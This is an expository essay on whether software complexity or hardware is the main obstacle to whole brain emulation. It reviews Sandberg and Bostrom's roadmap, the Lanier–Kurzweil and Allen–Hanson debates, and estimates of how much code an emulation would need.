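# Whether software complexity limits brain emulation more than hardware does

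## What a brain-emulation program consists of, and what the claim says

Whole brain emulation, usually called "uploading" in popular writing, is a proposed way to reproduce a particular brain in a computer. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a machine large enough to hold it. If this worked, the model would behave essentially as the original brain would have. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons (nerve cells) and between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another. At that date, nobody had imaged more than about one cubic millimetre of human brain finely enough to show its synapses.

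Computing power is the easiest requirement of brain emulation to forecast, because it has followed long and fairly steady trends. Some critics think the real obstacle is software. They expect the machines to be ready long before anyone can write the program, and they think programmers may never be able to write it. Judging that claim requires knowing what the program would contain, and much of what goes into an emulation is not part of the program.

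### Emulation and simulation

The term "emulation" comes from computing. A laptop can run games written for a 1980s console by using an emulator, a program that reproduces step by step what the console's processor did to the contents of its memory. The emulator leaves out the voltages inside the console's chips because nothing in the games depends on them. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), applies the idea to brains. In it, "emulation" means a model that reproduces a system's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation reproduces only some of the system's properties, or only its outward results.

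They also give a formal version. Let a system have a state x, which changes by a rule f under inputs I and produces outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once the states are matched one to one. A brain model is unlikely to pass the strict test, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and two copies that start with a tiny difference will then diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

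Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it were asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make up a memory, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

The difference affects how much has to be programmed. Someone writing a simulation can use any method that produces the right outputs, but has to invent that method. An emulation copies the brain part by part, so most of its detail can come from measurement.

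### Scanning, translation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three capabilities, and only some of the parts are software.

| Capability | Part | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Preparing, slicing and imaging the brain | Laboratory work and instruments |
| Translation | Aligning images, removing noise, filling gaps, tracing cells | Software |
| Translation | Identifying cell types and synapses, estimating their properties, storing the results | Software that depends on neuroscience |
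| Translation | Mathematical model of neurons and synapses | Neuroscience |
| Translation | Efficient implementation of that model | Software |
| Simulation | Storage, bandwidth, processors | Hardware |
| Simulation | Body and environment | Software |

Scanning is mostly a laboratory problem. Technicians would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice, which destroys the brain. Software runs the instruments, but the hard parts are speed, resolution and avoiding damage.

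Translation turns the images into model data, which list the brain's neurons, their connections and the properties of both. Programs line up neighbouring slices, follow each cell's outline from one slice to the next, find the synapses, and estimate how strong each synapse is. The estimate depends on neuroscience as much as on programming, because a program can recover a synapse's strength from an image only if strength leaves a visible trace.

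The roadmap also files under translation the program that runs the finished model. That program is a different kind of object and is better treated separately, as the simulation engine, which updates every modelled neuron and synapse from one moment to the next. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent engine from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany that repeats four phases. The processors first update each neuron's state and record which neurons have fired. They then pack the firings into compact lists and, in the third phase, send the lists to the processors that hold the receiving synapses. Finally, those processors look up each receiving synapse and add its weight to the target neuron's pending input, timed by the synapse's delay. None of these phases contains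 instructions for any particular neuron. The test model had about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, representing the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, and ran 22.7 times faster than the living tissue.

An emulation also needs a body and surroundings, at least if it is to run for long. The software Sandberg and Bostrom describe includes a body simulator that converts motor signals into movement and returns sensations, an environment simulator, and a supervising program that allocates computing resources, keeps backups and provides security. They judged in 2008 that existing video game engines could probably supply an environment good enough for testing.

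Zanichelli and colleagues instead divide the work into recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and emulating and embodying it. They list recording separately because a map of connections does not show how the connected cells behave. Electron microscopes, which have produced nearly all existing maps at this resolution, show little of the molecular detail that determines a synapse's strength or how readily a neuron fires.

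### Levels of emulation

The engine's required contents depend on how finely it models the brain. The roadmap uses eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scale that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. A level 1 model consists of large functional modules, and a level 11 model consists of quantum interactions in and between molecules. In an informal poll, the participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6.

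Level 4 is a spiking neural network, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, and each synapse has a strength that can change. Level 5 adds the electrical state of the cell membrane. It usually divides each neuron into many small compartments and tracks the voltages, currents and ion concentrations in each, along with the ion channels (the pores that carry the currents). Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and the products of the cell's metabolism.

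The consensus was loose. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9, which cover the states and positions of protein complexes, might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala took level 4 as the minimum for capturing an individual brain and thought that level 6 or finer would probably be necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues count the necessary degree of biological detail among the field's central unresolved questions.

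A coarse model needs little computing, but someone must first understand what whole regions of the brain compute and then express that in code. A finer model simulates simpler, better-understood processes but needs more data and processing. Arguments based on the difficulty of programming therefore apply most strongly to the coarse levels, which the workshop mostly set aside.

### Code, model data, computing power and knowledge

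A brain emulation needs four things: code, which programmers write; model data, which are translated from a brain scan; computing power, which is bought; and knowledge of how neurons work, which comes from experiments. Code and data are also separate in an emulator for an old game console. The emulator is code and the games copied from their cartridges are data, so whoever writes the emulator does not have to rewrite the games.

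The sizes involved show why code and data need separate accounts. Take 100 trillion connections, the low end of the estimate for a human brain. For each one Schöfmann and colleagues store seven bytes: four for the weight, one for the delay and two for the address of the target neuron. Two bytes can tell about 65,000 targets apart, which is enough within one of their groups of processors. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes five. (The sending neuron needs no entry of its own, because the list is sorted by sender.) That makes ten bytes per connection:

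100 trillion connections × 10 bytes = 10¹⁴ × 10 bytes = 10¹⁵ bytes, or one petabyte.

Other estimates are similar. Fiala's format needed about 16 bytes per synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed eight bytes at level 4 but assumed ten times as many connections, which gave eight petabytes.

An automated process produces this data from images of the brain, so nobody has to type it. If a petabyte were program text, at 40 characters to the line, it would run to 25 trillion lines and the project would be hopeless. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain at ten-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which is at least two million petabytes. The finished list is small enough to fit on El Capitan, an American supercomputer with 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Doubling the number of connections doubles the list without adding a new rule to the engine, though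 spreading the work over more processors can take a good deal of engineering.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, have done that engineering at full human scale. On the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, they simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses across 18,432 computing nodes. Without a scan of anybody's synapses, they derived the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which is far too coarse to show a synapse. To save memory, the program regenerated connections as needed by a repeatable calculation. A particular person's connections follow no such formula, so the program would have to store them one by one. Sandberg and Bostrom made the same objection in 2008 to an earlier simulation that generated its synapses on demand. The Shenzhen run is therefore a human-scale simulation, not an emulation. Much of the difference is missing measurements and missing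 neuroscience, although a finer level of detail would also require a more capable engine.

The four ingredients overlap somewhat. Programmers need to know how a neuron behaves before they can code a rule for updating it. The simplest spiking model in common use takes very little programming, since it needs only one differential equation and a rule for resetting the neuron after it fires, but only experiments can settle whether it is good enough for a given cell. The programs that trace neurons through images are largely neural networks, whose internal settings are learned from training examples rather than written by programmers.

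Still, mixing up the four leads to bad inferences, because a missing program and a missing measurement have the same visible result, an emulation that does not work. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that biologists had mapped the whole 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically. A worm model that failed because it lacked those measurements would be no evidence about the difficulty of software.

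### The claim in numbered premises

The claim about software can now take a definite form.

1. The program for an emulation must be very large or very intricate.
2. The size and intricacy of the programs that programmers can build has a limit, or grows slowly.
3. Computing power grows faster, and will reach what an emulation needs sooner.
4. Therefore the software arrives last, or never.

The claim that the software will come last is separate from the claim that it will never come. S is the size of the program an emulation needs, and C(t) is the size of the largest program that programmers can build in year t. Size also stands in for intricacy, which is harder to measure. The software becomes possible when C(t) reaches S. The weaker claim, software lag, is that this happens after sufficient hardware exists. The stronger claim, the complexity ceiling, is that C(t) levels off below S, so the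 software never becomes possible, however good the hardware gets.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise. If S is modest, C(t) may have passed it years ago, and its slow growth would not matter. Even if the argument shows that software will come later than hardware, it does not show that software will come last, because scanning or neuroscience could take longer than either.

Which technology arrives last affects how much warning society gets. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that if computing power were the limiting factor, emulations of larger and larger animals would appear one after another, giving society time to prepare. If the last obstacle were image interpretation or neural modelling, human emulation could follow soon after the first success and run on relatively small computers. The world would then have a hardware overhang, meaning that more computing power would already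 exist than the first working emulation needed.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. The evidence on program size comes from counts of the code in existing simulators and theoretical estimates of how long the instructions have to be. A large existing simulator does not prove that the program must be large, since a smaller one might also work. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that neural simulators often grow complex because their designers want other scientists to be able to extend them, which an emulation might not require once the neuroscience is settled. The premise would gain support if the many types of neuron (as many as 10,000, by one estimate they cite) each needed separately written rules, and lose support if the types differed only in the numbers fed into shared equations, because those numbers are data and not part of the program.

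The record of large software projects is evidence about what programmers can build. If there were a true ceiling, projects beyond a certain size would fail however much their sponsors spent. Slow growth would mean a long period in which the largest working programs hardly got larger. Tests of AI systems that write software are evidence about the same premise, because the argument doesn't require the programmers to be human.

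Whether software or hardware limits brain emulation depends on how far programming and computing power each are from their targets, as well as how fast each is improving. The hardware target depends on the level of emulation. By the roadmap's figures, level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4, so the software could be ready after the hardware for a level 4 emulation but before it for a level 6 emulation.

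The most direct evidence for the conclusion would be a small animal that researchers could not emulate because nobody could write the program, even though they had a complete scan, measured cell properties, well-tested rules and ample computing power. Simulation engines that were ready to use but lacked measurements would be evidence against it, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe present models as severely short of data. A working emulation of any animal would refute the complexity ceiling for brains of that size. It would not refute software lag, because the program could still have arrived late.

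## The argument that software falls behind hardware, and the replies

The best-known arguments about whether software can keep up with hardware come from a debate about artificial intelligence. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, critics told him that hardware might be improving exponentially but software was "stuck in the mud", as he recalled in an essay excerpted in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). Most of the writers who developed that objection were thinking of artificial intelligence or programming in general, and few discussed copying a brain, so their arguments need checking against what an emulation's program would contain.

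### Lanier's case

Jaron Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) gave the fullest early statement of the objection. Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, was writing about the wonders his colleagues expected from faster computers, above all machines that would design their own successors. He pointed out that someone would have to write the software that started such a process, and that people had shown no sign of being able to.

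He accepted Moore's law, which he took to mean that a given sum of money buys about twice as much computation every year and a half, but he rejected the belief that software would improve along with it. If anything, he saw a reverse Moore's law, with programs growing slower and more bloated until they had used up each gain in speed and memory. He admitted that this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and programmers were learning to run larger databases.

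His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 the job took an hour. By 2000 he had a far faster laptop with a far bigger disk, and he had to leave the program running overnight.

Part of his explanation is that, for many tasks, doubling the amount of data more than doubles the work. A program that compares every file with every other makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 files and about two million for 2,000 files, so a computer twice as fast with twice as many files takes twice as long. Hardware also improves unevenly. Disks had improved faster than the connections that carry data to and from them, and the connections became a bottleneck.

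The rest of the explanation concerns how people write programs. Lanier wrote that "software breaks before it bends", meaning that a small error can stop a program altogether. He blamed this brittleness for the survival of old code, because changing code that works is risky and expensive. As a program grows, more of it is legacy code, and its programmers spend more effort on small incompatibilities between pieces that different people wrote for different purposes. A year later, in *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, Lanier (2001) gave the computer file as an example. Until the early 1980s some designers wanted to do without files, and an unreleased version of the Macintosh had none. Then Unix, the Macintosh and Microsoft's systems all adopted files, and abandoning them became practically impossible.

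Haste makes these problems worse. Few programmers take the time to make the next programmer's job easier, and Moore's law adds to the rush because new machines need new versions of the software. Lanier suspected that the same habits might appear even if something other than people wrote the code. He concluded that hardware would not improve fast enough under Moore's law to overcome all these problems without intellectual advances that nobody could foresee. He called it "essentially impossible" to get computers to do complex things reliably while keeping the software easy to modify, and said programmers could only approximate this at great expense.

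Lanier left open whether software is unwieldy because people make mistakes or because of what software is, a question he thought more important than any other if predictions like Kurzweil's had any credibility. As "metaphorical support" for the second answer, he compared species to programs. Bacteria adapt quickly to a new drug but would need an enormously long time to evolve into owls, and he suggested that the parts of software that can change fast also cannot change very much. The comparison is weak evidence about programmers, because they can plan and evolution cannot. Lanier remarked in the same essay that people had invented the wheel and evolution apparently had not.

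His mathematical point has less bearing on emulation than it seems to. An overhead that grows faster than the data makes a program need more computing power, but it does not make the program harder to write. The overhead is also fairly mild for brains, because a simulation engine has to process only the connections that exist. There are between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of these, compared with about 7 × 10²¹ if each of the 86 billion neurons contacted every other. His remark about bottlenecks applies more directly, because processors that simulate different parts of a brain must keep exchanging data on which neurons have fired.

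Brittleness and legacy code do affect how hard a program is to write. Lanier came closest to giving evidence about brain models in 2001, when he commented that the good simulations in biology, including some in neuroscience, had been enormously expensive. The first surgical simulation had needed 18 years and 5,000 patients before anyone could test its usability. The use of so many patients suggests that a good part of the expense came from measuring and checking, which better programmers would not have avoided.

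### Brooks on essential and accidental difficulty

In *No Silver Bullet*, the software engineer Fred Brooks (1987) had already posed Lanier's question more precisely. He used Aristotle's terms to divide the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties are inherent in software and lie in working out the data, the rules and how they fit together, and getting all of it exactly right. The accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as having to express a calculation in terms of a particular machine's bits and registers.

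Better tools remove accidental difficulty. Brooks reported that most observers credited high-level programming languages, which let a programmer ignore the machine's registers, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. But gains of this kind run out. Suppose a share *e* of the total effort is essential. Removing everything else multiplies productivity by at most

1/e,

so a tenfold gain is possible only if at least nine-tenths of the present work is accidental. Brooks doubted that it was. He predicted that no single invention would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, and that software would never show "twofold gains every two years".

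This is an argument for slow growth and gives no support to a ceiling. Brooks expected that steady work on many smaller innovations could bring a tenfold improvement eventually. He also thought the comparison with hardware was an odd one to make, because hardware was the exception. No other technology in history had improved a millionfold in price and performance within 30 years. (A millionfold gain in 30 years is a doubling every 18 months, the same rate that Lanier used.)

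Brooks thought that software is complex by nature because a program contains hardly any repeated parts. Buildings, cars and computers contain many copies of the same part, but a programmer who notices two similar parts turns them into one routine and calls it twice. A bigger program therefore has more distinct parts, and since the parts interact, complexity grows faster than size.

The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for brain emulation, because neurons that obey the same equations are copies of one part and can share one routine. Brooks saw a similar advantage in the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied a general reasoning program to a long list of rules collected from specialists. He thought their most important feature was that they kept the complexity of the subject out of the program. An emulation similarly keeps the complexity of an individual brain out of the simulation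 program.

Emulation also eases the task that Brooks considered hardest, deciding exactly what to build. He wrote that customers do not know what they want in enough detail, and that even an instruction to make the new system work like the old one fails, because nobody ever wants exactly that. The sponsor of an emulation does want the new system to work exactly like the old one, so the open questions are about what neurons do, and experimenters have to answer them. People still have to design the software that turns images into model data as they would any other program, and anyone building a very coarse model must first work out what a whole brain region computes.

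Brooks did not expect artificial intelligence to make programmers much more productive. He argued that the hard part of building software was deciding what the code should say, so help with writing it could bring only marginal gains. Researchers can now check that prediction by testing current AI programmers.

### Kurzweil's reply to Lanier

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a field's future by the difficulty of one's present work. He recalled that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many dismissed the goal of finishing within 15 years. The job would have taken 10,000 years at a constant speed, but it takes a little over 13 if the speed doubles every year. However, sequencing is measurement by machine, so the example is more encouraging for brain scanning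 than for programming.

Kurzweil replied that complex software was already landing airliners and monitoring patients in intensive care, and that he knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software. These examples show that complex programs can be reliable. But Lanier had complained about programs that must be both reliable and easy to change, and he had conceded that spending a great deal of money could come close to achieving this. Landing software may well have been that expensive.

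Kurzweil replied to the complaint about slowness that users keep asking for more. He argued that if they settled for the functions of an old program, faster machines would soon remove the delays. He used speech recognition to measure software's progress. A package that recognised 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, and one that recognised 100,000 words cost $50 in 2001, so the price per word fell by a factor of 10,000. But price is a poor guide to the effort of writing a program. As Brooks had explained, nearly all the cost of software lies in developing it, and a mass market spreads that cost over many buyers. The newer package also ran on much better hardware.

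A more important part of Kurzweil's reply concerns self-organising methods. He worked on pattern recognition, where programmers used neural networks, Markov models (which learn the probabilities of sequences) and genetic algorithms (which breed solutions by variation and selection). The programmer writes a fairly short procedure, and the complexity of the result comes from the data or the selection process. He argued that such a system can become very intricate without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. He thought the software needed to emulate a brain would therefore not have to grow dramatically more complex, and he supported this with an argument from the small size of the human genome. He did not think these methods made intelligence easy to produce.

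If Kurzweil is right about such methods, an intricate system does not require an intricate program. Emulation relies on the same principle. However, a neural network can learn to recognise speech using any internal settings that work, whereas an emulation needs the settings of one particular brain, which can only be found by measuring it.

Kurzweil then estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. He based the software estimate on his own experience over 40 years and mentioned no measured series. He recalled that his teams of three or four people now did in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or more to do 25 years earlier. If the earlier work took 12 people a year and the later work took three months, the effort fell from 12 person-years to a little under one. That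 is roughly a 14-fold gain in 25 years, or a doubling every six and a half years, so his estimate fits his recollection.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain by 2020, and he expected the software around 2030. He thus conceded a software lag of about ten years, but he disagreed with Lanier about how long the lag would last and whether it would ever end.

He used "emulate" more loosely than Sandberg and Bostrom did. He proposed to work out the methods of several hundred brain regions and replace clusters of neurons with algorithms that do the same job. His main example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing and used the models to pick out one speaker against background noise. With this approach, people must understand each region before they can program it, so some of the ten-year lag is time for neuroscience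 research.

### Vinge's stalled hardware

Every writer so far assumes that computers keep improving whatever happens to software. Vernor Vinge, a novelist who had taught mathematics and computer science, described a future in which they do not. He was well known for predicting a technological Singularity, the point at which people create or become something more intelligent than themselves and the future becomes unimaginable. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) asked how that prediction could fail and answered that people might never work out how to "do the software".

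In this scenario, projects that try to exploit the new hardware fail more and more spectacularly, and sponsors have to abandon some of them. (In the talk, Vinge mentioned real failures at the FBI, in air traffic control and at the IRS.) Buyers then see no reason to pay for faster machines that nobody can use properly. Manufacturers slow down their schedules, and Moore's law stops before it reaches any physical barrier. Research on new materials also suffers, because it depends on new generations of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving longest, so the world ends up with huge databases and no software that can use them well. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

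He wrote in his notes for the talk that he still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome, barring a catastrophe. He presented the alternative as a planning exercise.

Two years earlier, Vinge (2005), speaking to the USENIX computing conference, had sketched a similar scenario under the title "Legacy Software Forever". It included a half-joking law. If H is the power of the hardware and E the greatest possible effectiveness of the software, then

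E = k log H,

where k is a constant. When hardware doubles every year, log H rises by the same amount every year, so exponential progress in machines yields only steady, linear progress in what the machines can usefully do. Even this law sets no upper limit. As one possible cause of the stagnation, though, Vinge suggested that programmers might find themselves unable to manage complexity above a certain level. That would be a complexity ceiling in the full sense, and he gave no evidence for it beyond the symptoms one might watch for.

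A stall of this kind would change the argument about emulation, which assumes that hardware reaches its target. If chips stopped improving because ordinary software had failed, emulation could lack both the software and the hardware it needs, and no hardware overhang would build up. Vinge's idea of databases without software also has a close counterpart in emulation, a stored set of brain images that no program can turn into model data.

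Vinge's scenario depends on buyers needing complicated new software before they can use more computing power. Brain simulation does not fit that condition well, since an existing simulation engine can use more power by running a larger model. But neuroscientists are too small a market to keep the chip industry growing, so weak demand from other buyers could still slow the hardware progress that brain simulation needs.

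### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *Technology Review*, and Kurzweil replied in the same magazine. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces long passages from both articles. Allen and Greaves argued that running existing software faster would not produce superhuman intelligence. They said it would require much more capable programs, which people could write only after gaining a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that this understanding had barely begun.

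They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, they argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories must be. Progress in neuroscience is irregular, and each discovery tends to reveal further complications.

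Unlike Lanier and Vinge, Allen and Greaves considered copying a brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary of their essay, lists three ways they thought the necessary software might be produced: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought duplication would fail because even a good scan leaves out how the parts behave, and knowledge of that is scarce and not growing exponentially. As an example, they said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*.

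The complexity brake therefore slows neuroscience directly, and slows programming only because programmers need the results of neuroscience. If Allen and Greaves are right, the last thing programmers will be waiting for is knowledge about neurons. Their essay often argues well against early emulation, but it gives little support to the claim that the code itself is the obstacle.

Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Whether this answers Allen and Greaves depends on what needs to be understood. An emulation doesn't need a theory of what a brain region computes, just as a detailed enough model of a bird's moving body would fly without a theory of flight. But it does need rules for how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, and Allen and Greaves thought the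 scan lacked those rules.

Allen and Greaves objected that exponential trends are not physical laws and can end. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he had borrowed. According to the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, Kurzweil compared technological progress to thermodynamics, which predicts the behaviour of a gas although nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He held that the overall trend is similarly regular even though individual projects are unpredictable. This comparison depends on the record of past progress, and the record he cited consists of price-performance and capacity, which measure hardware. The complexity brake concerns the growth of understanding, for which neither side produced a measure. AI Impacts made the same criticism of Allen, arguing that without comparable measures of progress,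 nobody can tell whether slow progress will miss a particular date.

Kurzweil made a stronger argument against the idea that every structure in the brain is unique. He argued that the brain must be highly repetitive, with around a billion similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex and billions of repeated patterns of neurons in the cerebellum. If so, a limited set of rules might describe most of it. He granted that experience adds a great deal more information, which would be model data in an emulation. However, he was not defending emulation. He wanted to find the brain's methods and use them to build intelligent machines, and he wrote that he had never proposed simulating an entire brain from the bottom up without understanding what its parts do.

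### Thirty years at two speeds

Kurzweil's estimate from 2001 shows how large the gap between hardware and software could become. Hardware that doubles every year doubles 30 times in 30 years, while productivity that doubles every six years doubles five times:

hardware: 2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion,  productivity: 2⁵ = 32.

Hardware outgrows software by a factor of about 34 million, but this result is sensitive to the doubling time chosen for hardware. With the 18 months that Lanier and Brooks gave, hardware grows about a millionfold in 30 years and outgrows software by a factor of about 33,000.

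Either figure sounds decisive, but the gap only matters if a bigger machine needs a bigger program. Suppose the size of the necessary program grows as some power *a* of the hardware, and suppose the labour of writing it is proportional to its size divided by productivity. After *t* years at Kurzweil's rates,

labour needed = 2^(at) / 2^(t/6) = 2^((a − 1/6)t).

The labour rises if *a* is greater than one-sixth and falls if it is less.

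| How the program grows with the machine | Program size after 30 years | Labour needed after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (a = 0) | Unchanged | 1/32 of today's |
| As the sixth root (a = 1/6) | 32 times larger | Unchanged |
| As the square root (a = 1/2) | 33,000 times larger | 1,000 times today's |
| In proportion (a = 1) | 1.07 billion times larger | 34 million times today's |

Lanier and Vinge were describing software towards the bottom of the table, where users or sponsors expect every new machine to perform new functions and someone has to program those functions. A simulation engine that stays at one level of detail belongs near the top, because simulating a larger brain mostly requires more data.

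Moving to a finer level is a harder case because the engine then needs new rules. Level 6 needs ten million times the computing power of level 4. At one doubling a year, hardware takes about 23 years to grow that much, while productivity rises about 15-fold. Software would fall behind only if the level 6 engine took more than 15 times as much labour as the level 4 engine. The margin in lines of code is smaller if Brooks is right that complexity grows faster than size. If labour grew as the square of a program's length, for example, the level 6 engine could be only about four times as long as the level 4 engine before software fell behind.

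The starting point matters as much as the rates of improvement. If labour is proportional to program length and a team's output doubles every six years, a program ten times larger than the largest the team can write today is 20 years away, and one a hundred times larger is 40 years away.

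## Estimates from theory of how much code has to be written

Nobody has finished a human brain emulation, so estimates of how much code one would need have had to come from theory. Some start from what the program would have to describe, and others from the amount of information in the human genome.

### Local rules and a database

The case for a short program starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that emulating a brain takes little understanding of the brain as a whole. The builders need a database of low-level facts about the brain and local update rules, which give the next state of each part from its present state and the signals reaching it. Knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals is logically separate from knowing why it is organised that way. A team could have all the knowledge of the first kind and still have no idea how the brain produces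 intelligence.

One of their examples is coherent oscillation, in which many neurons fire in a shared rhythm. Such rhythms may help the brain bind separate features into one concept. Even if they do, nobody would have to program the rhythms, because those that arise from the properties of neurons and their connections would also arise in a correct model of them.

The hypothesis depends on what physicists call scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following its atoms, because the light and the atoms behave on very different scales, but they can't do this for a turbulent fluid, where small movements keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no level below which detail stops mattering. They also write "little" understanding rather than "none" because researchers need some theory to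 recognise which data are relevant and some knowledge of higher-level behaviour to test the result.

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) asks which properties of a brain an emulation has to reproduce. If the wiring between neurons is enough, copying it is an extremely difficult but feasible engineering job. If the chemistry matters as well, he finds it much less clear how to build an emulation.

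### Porting a program without understanding it

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared uploading to porting a program, which means moving it to a new language or a new kind of computer. A programmer who understands the language of the original can port it without understanding what the program does. Hanson likened artificial intelligence research, by contrast, to writing a program from scratch. He supposed that computers would match the brain's power well before anyone could write software of human ability. He thought uploads might come first because of the same slow progress in software that Lanier took as a reason to doubt his colleagues' predictions.

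Porting software by emulating the old machine, as with the games console, requires especially little understanding of the software, because whoever writes the emulator doesn't have to study the games. Hanson later told John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the makers of an "em", his word for a brain emulation, need to understand only how each type of cell processes signals.

The technology writer Timothy Lee, whom Hanson (2011) quotes at length in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, thought the comparison between emulating a computer and emulating a brain failed. Engineers build a computer to a specification, so someone writing an emulator can learn from it which details to ignore. The brain has no specification, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out. Lee expected small errors in the neuron models to grow into large ones, as they do in weather forecasts.

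Emulating a machine can be difficult even when people designed it. Rosenthal (2015), writing about digital preservation, found that technical difficulties, scale and intellectual property prevented many current works from being emulated. Where emulation was feasible, it cost more than migration, the usual alternative, which converts works to newer formats. The legal barriers don't apply to brains, but the technical ones suggest that porting by emulation is not necessarily cheap.

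Hanson replied to Lee that evolution designs things too, and that a signal processor must be designed so that its outputs depend on its inputs and as little as possible on everything else going on inside it. A successful signal processor therefore isolates the few physical variables that carry signals from the far more numerous ones that do not. Weather is not a signal processor, so nothing has isolated its large-scale patterns from its small-scale ones. As evidence, Hanson pointed to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, and to people's ability to do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug. He also did not require a perfect copy and would be satisfied with a worker equivalent to a human on mild drugs.

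In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee (2011) thought that Hanson had changed his position. In passages that Hanson added to *Signal Mappers Decouple*, Lee remarked that finding the brain's key signals requires understanding in some detail how it works. He added that biologists knew a great deal about proteins but still could not compute in general how they fold, so a good model of each neuron might not make a whole brain computable. This second objection concerns computing power, not the length of the program. It is also dated, because AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since learned to predict the folded shapes of most proteins without simulating the folding.

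Lee's first objection is better, and the artificial ear illustrates it. Engineers could build one because they knew what the ear does for the brain, so they made a new device to do that job. This is closer to rewriting a program than to porting it. The success of artificial ears is good evidence that signals can be separated from other physical processes where sound enters the nervous system, but weaker evidence that they can be separated in neurons deep in the brain, whose job nobody can yet describe as well.

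### Code grows with the number of kinds

If the hypothesis about local rules is right, the size of the program follows a simple pattern. Let E be the length of the engine that all parts share, K the number of kinds of part that need their own rules, and r the average number of lines in the rules for one kind. Let N be the number of individual parts, and b the bytes needed to describe each of them. Then

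code ≈ E + K × r,  model data ≈ N × b.

The amount of code therefore grows with K, not with N. Emulating a human brain would take more code than emulating a mouse brain only to the extent that humans have kinds of parts, or kinds of interactions, that mice lack.

Estimates of K vary. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has proposed that the human brain has only a few hundred cell types, each behaving in roughly the same way at every synapse, according to *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a discussion of a plan for rapid progress on uploading. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, also thinks there are probably hundreds of neuron types. The highest estimate in the roadmap is 10,000. Nobody has measured r, so the table below uses two assumed values.

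| Kinds with their own rules | Code at 100 lines per kind | Code at 1,000 lines per kind |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30,000 lines | 300,000 lines |
| 3,000 | 300,000 lines | 3 million lines |
| 10,000 | 1 million lines | 10 million lines |

These are probably overestimates for neurons, since many types may differ only in the parameters of shared equations. The program could become much longer if each pair of types needed separate code for its interactions. Ten thousand types make about 50 million pairs, so at 100 lines per pair the program would run to five billion lines. Modellers avoid this by having all types affect one another through a shared variable, such as a voltage or the concentration of a chemical.

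Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that, besides neurons, any viable emulation must include the wiring, certain other cell types, modulatory systems such as hormones, the activity all of these produce, and the changes that activity makes to the wiring. The article does not consider the list intractable, although no existing model covers all of it.

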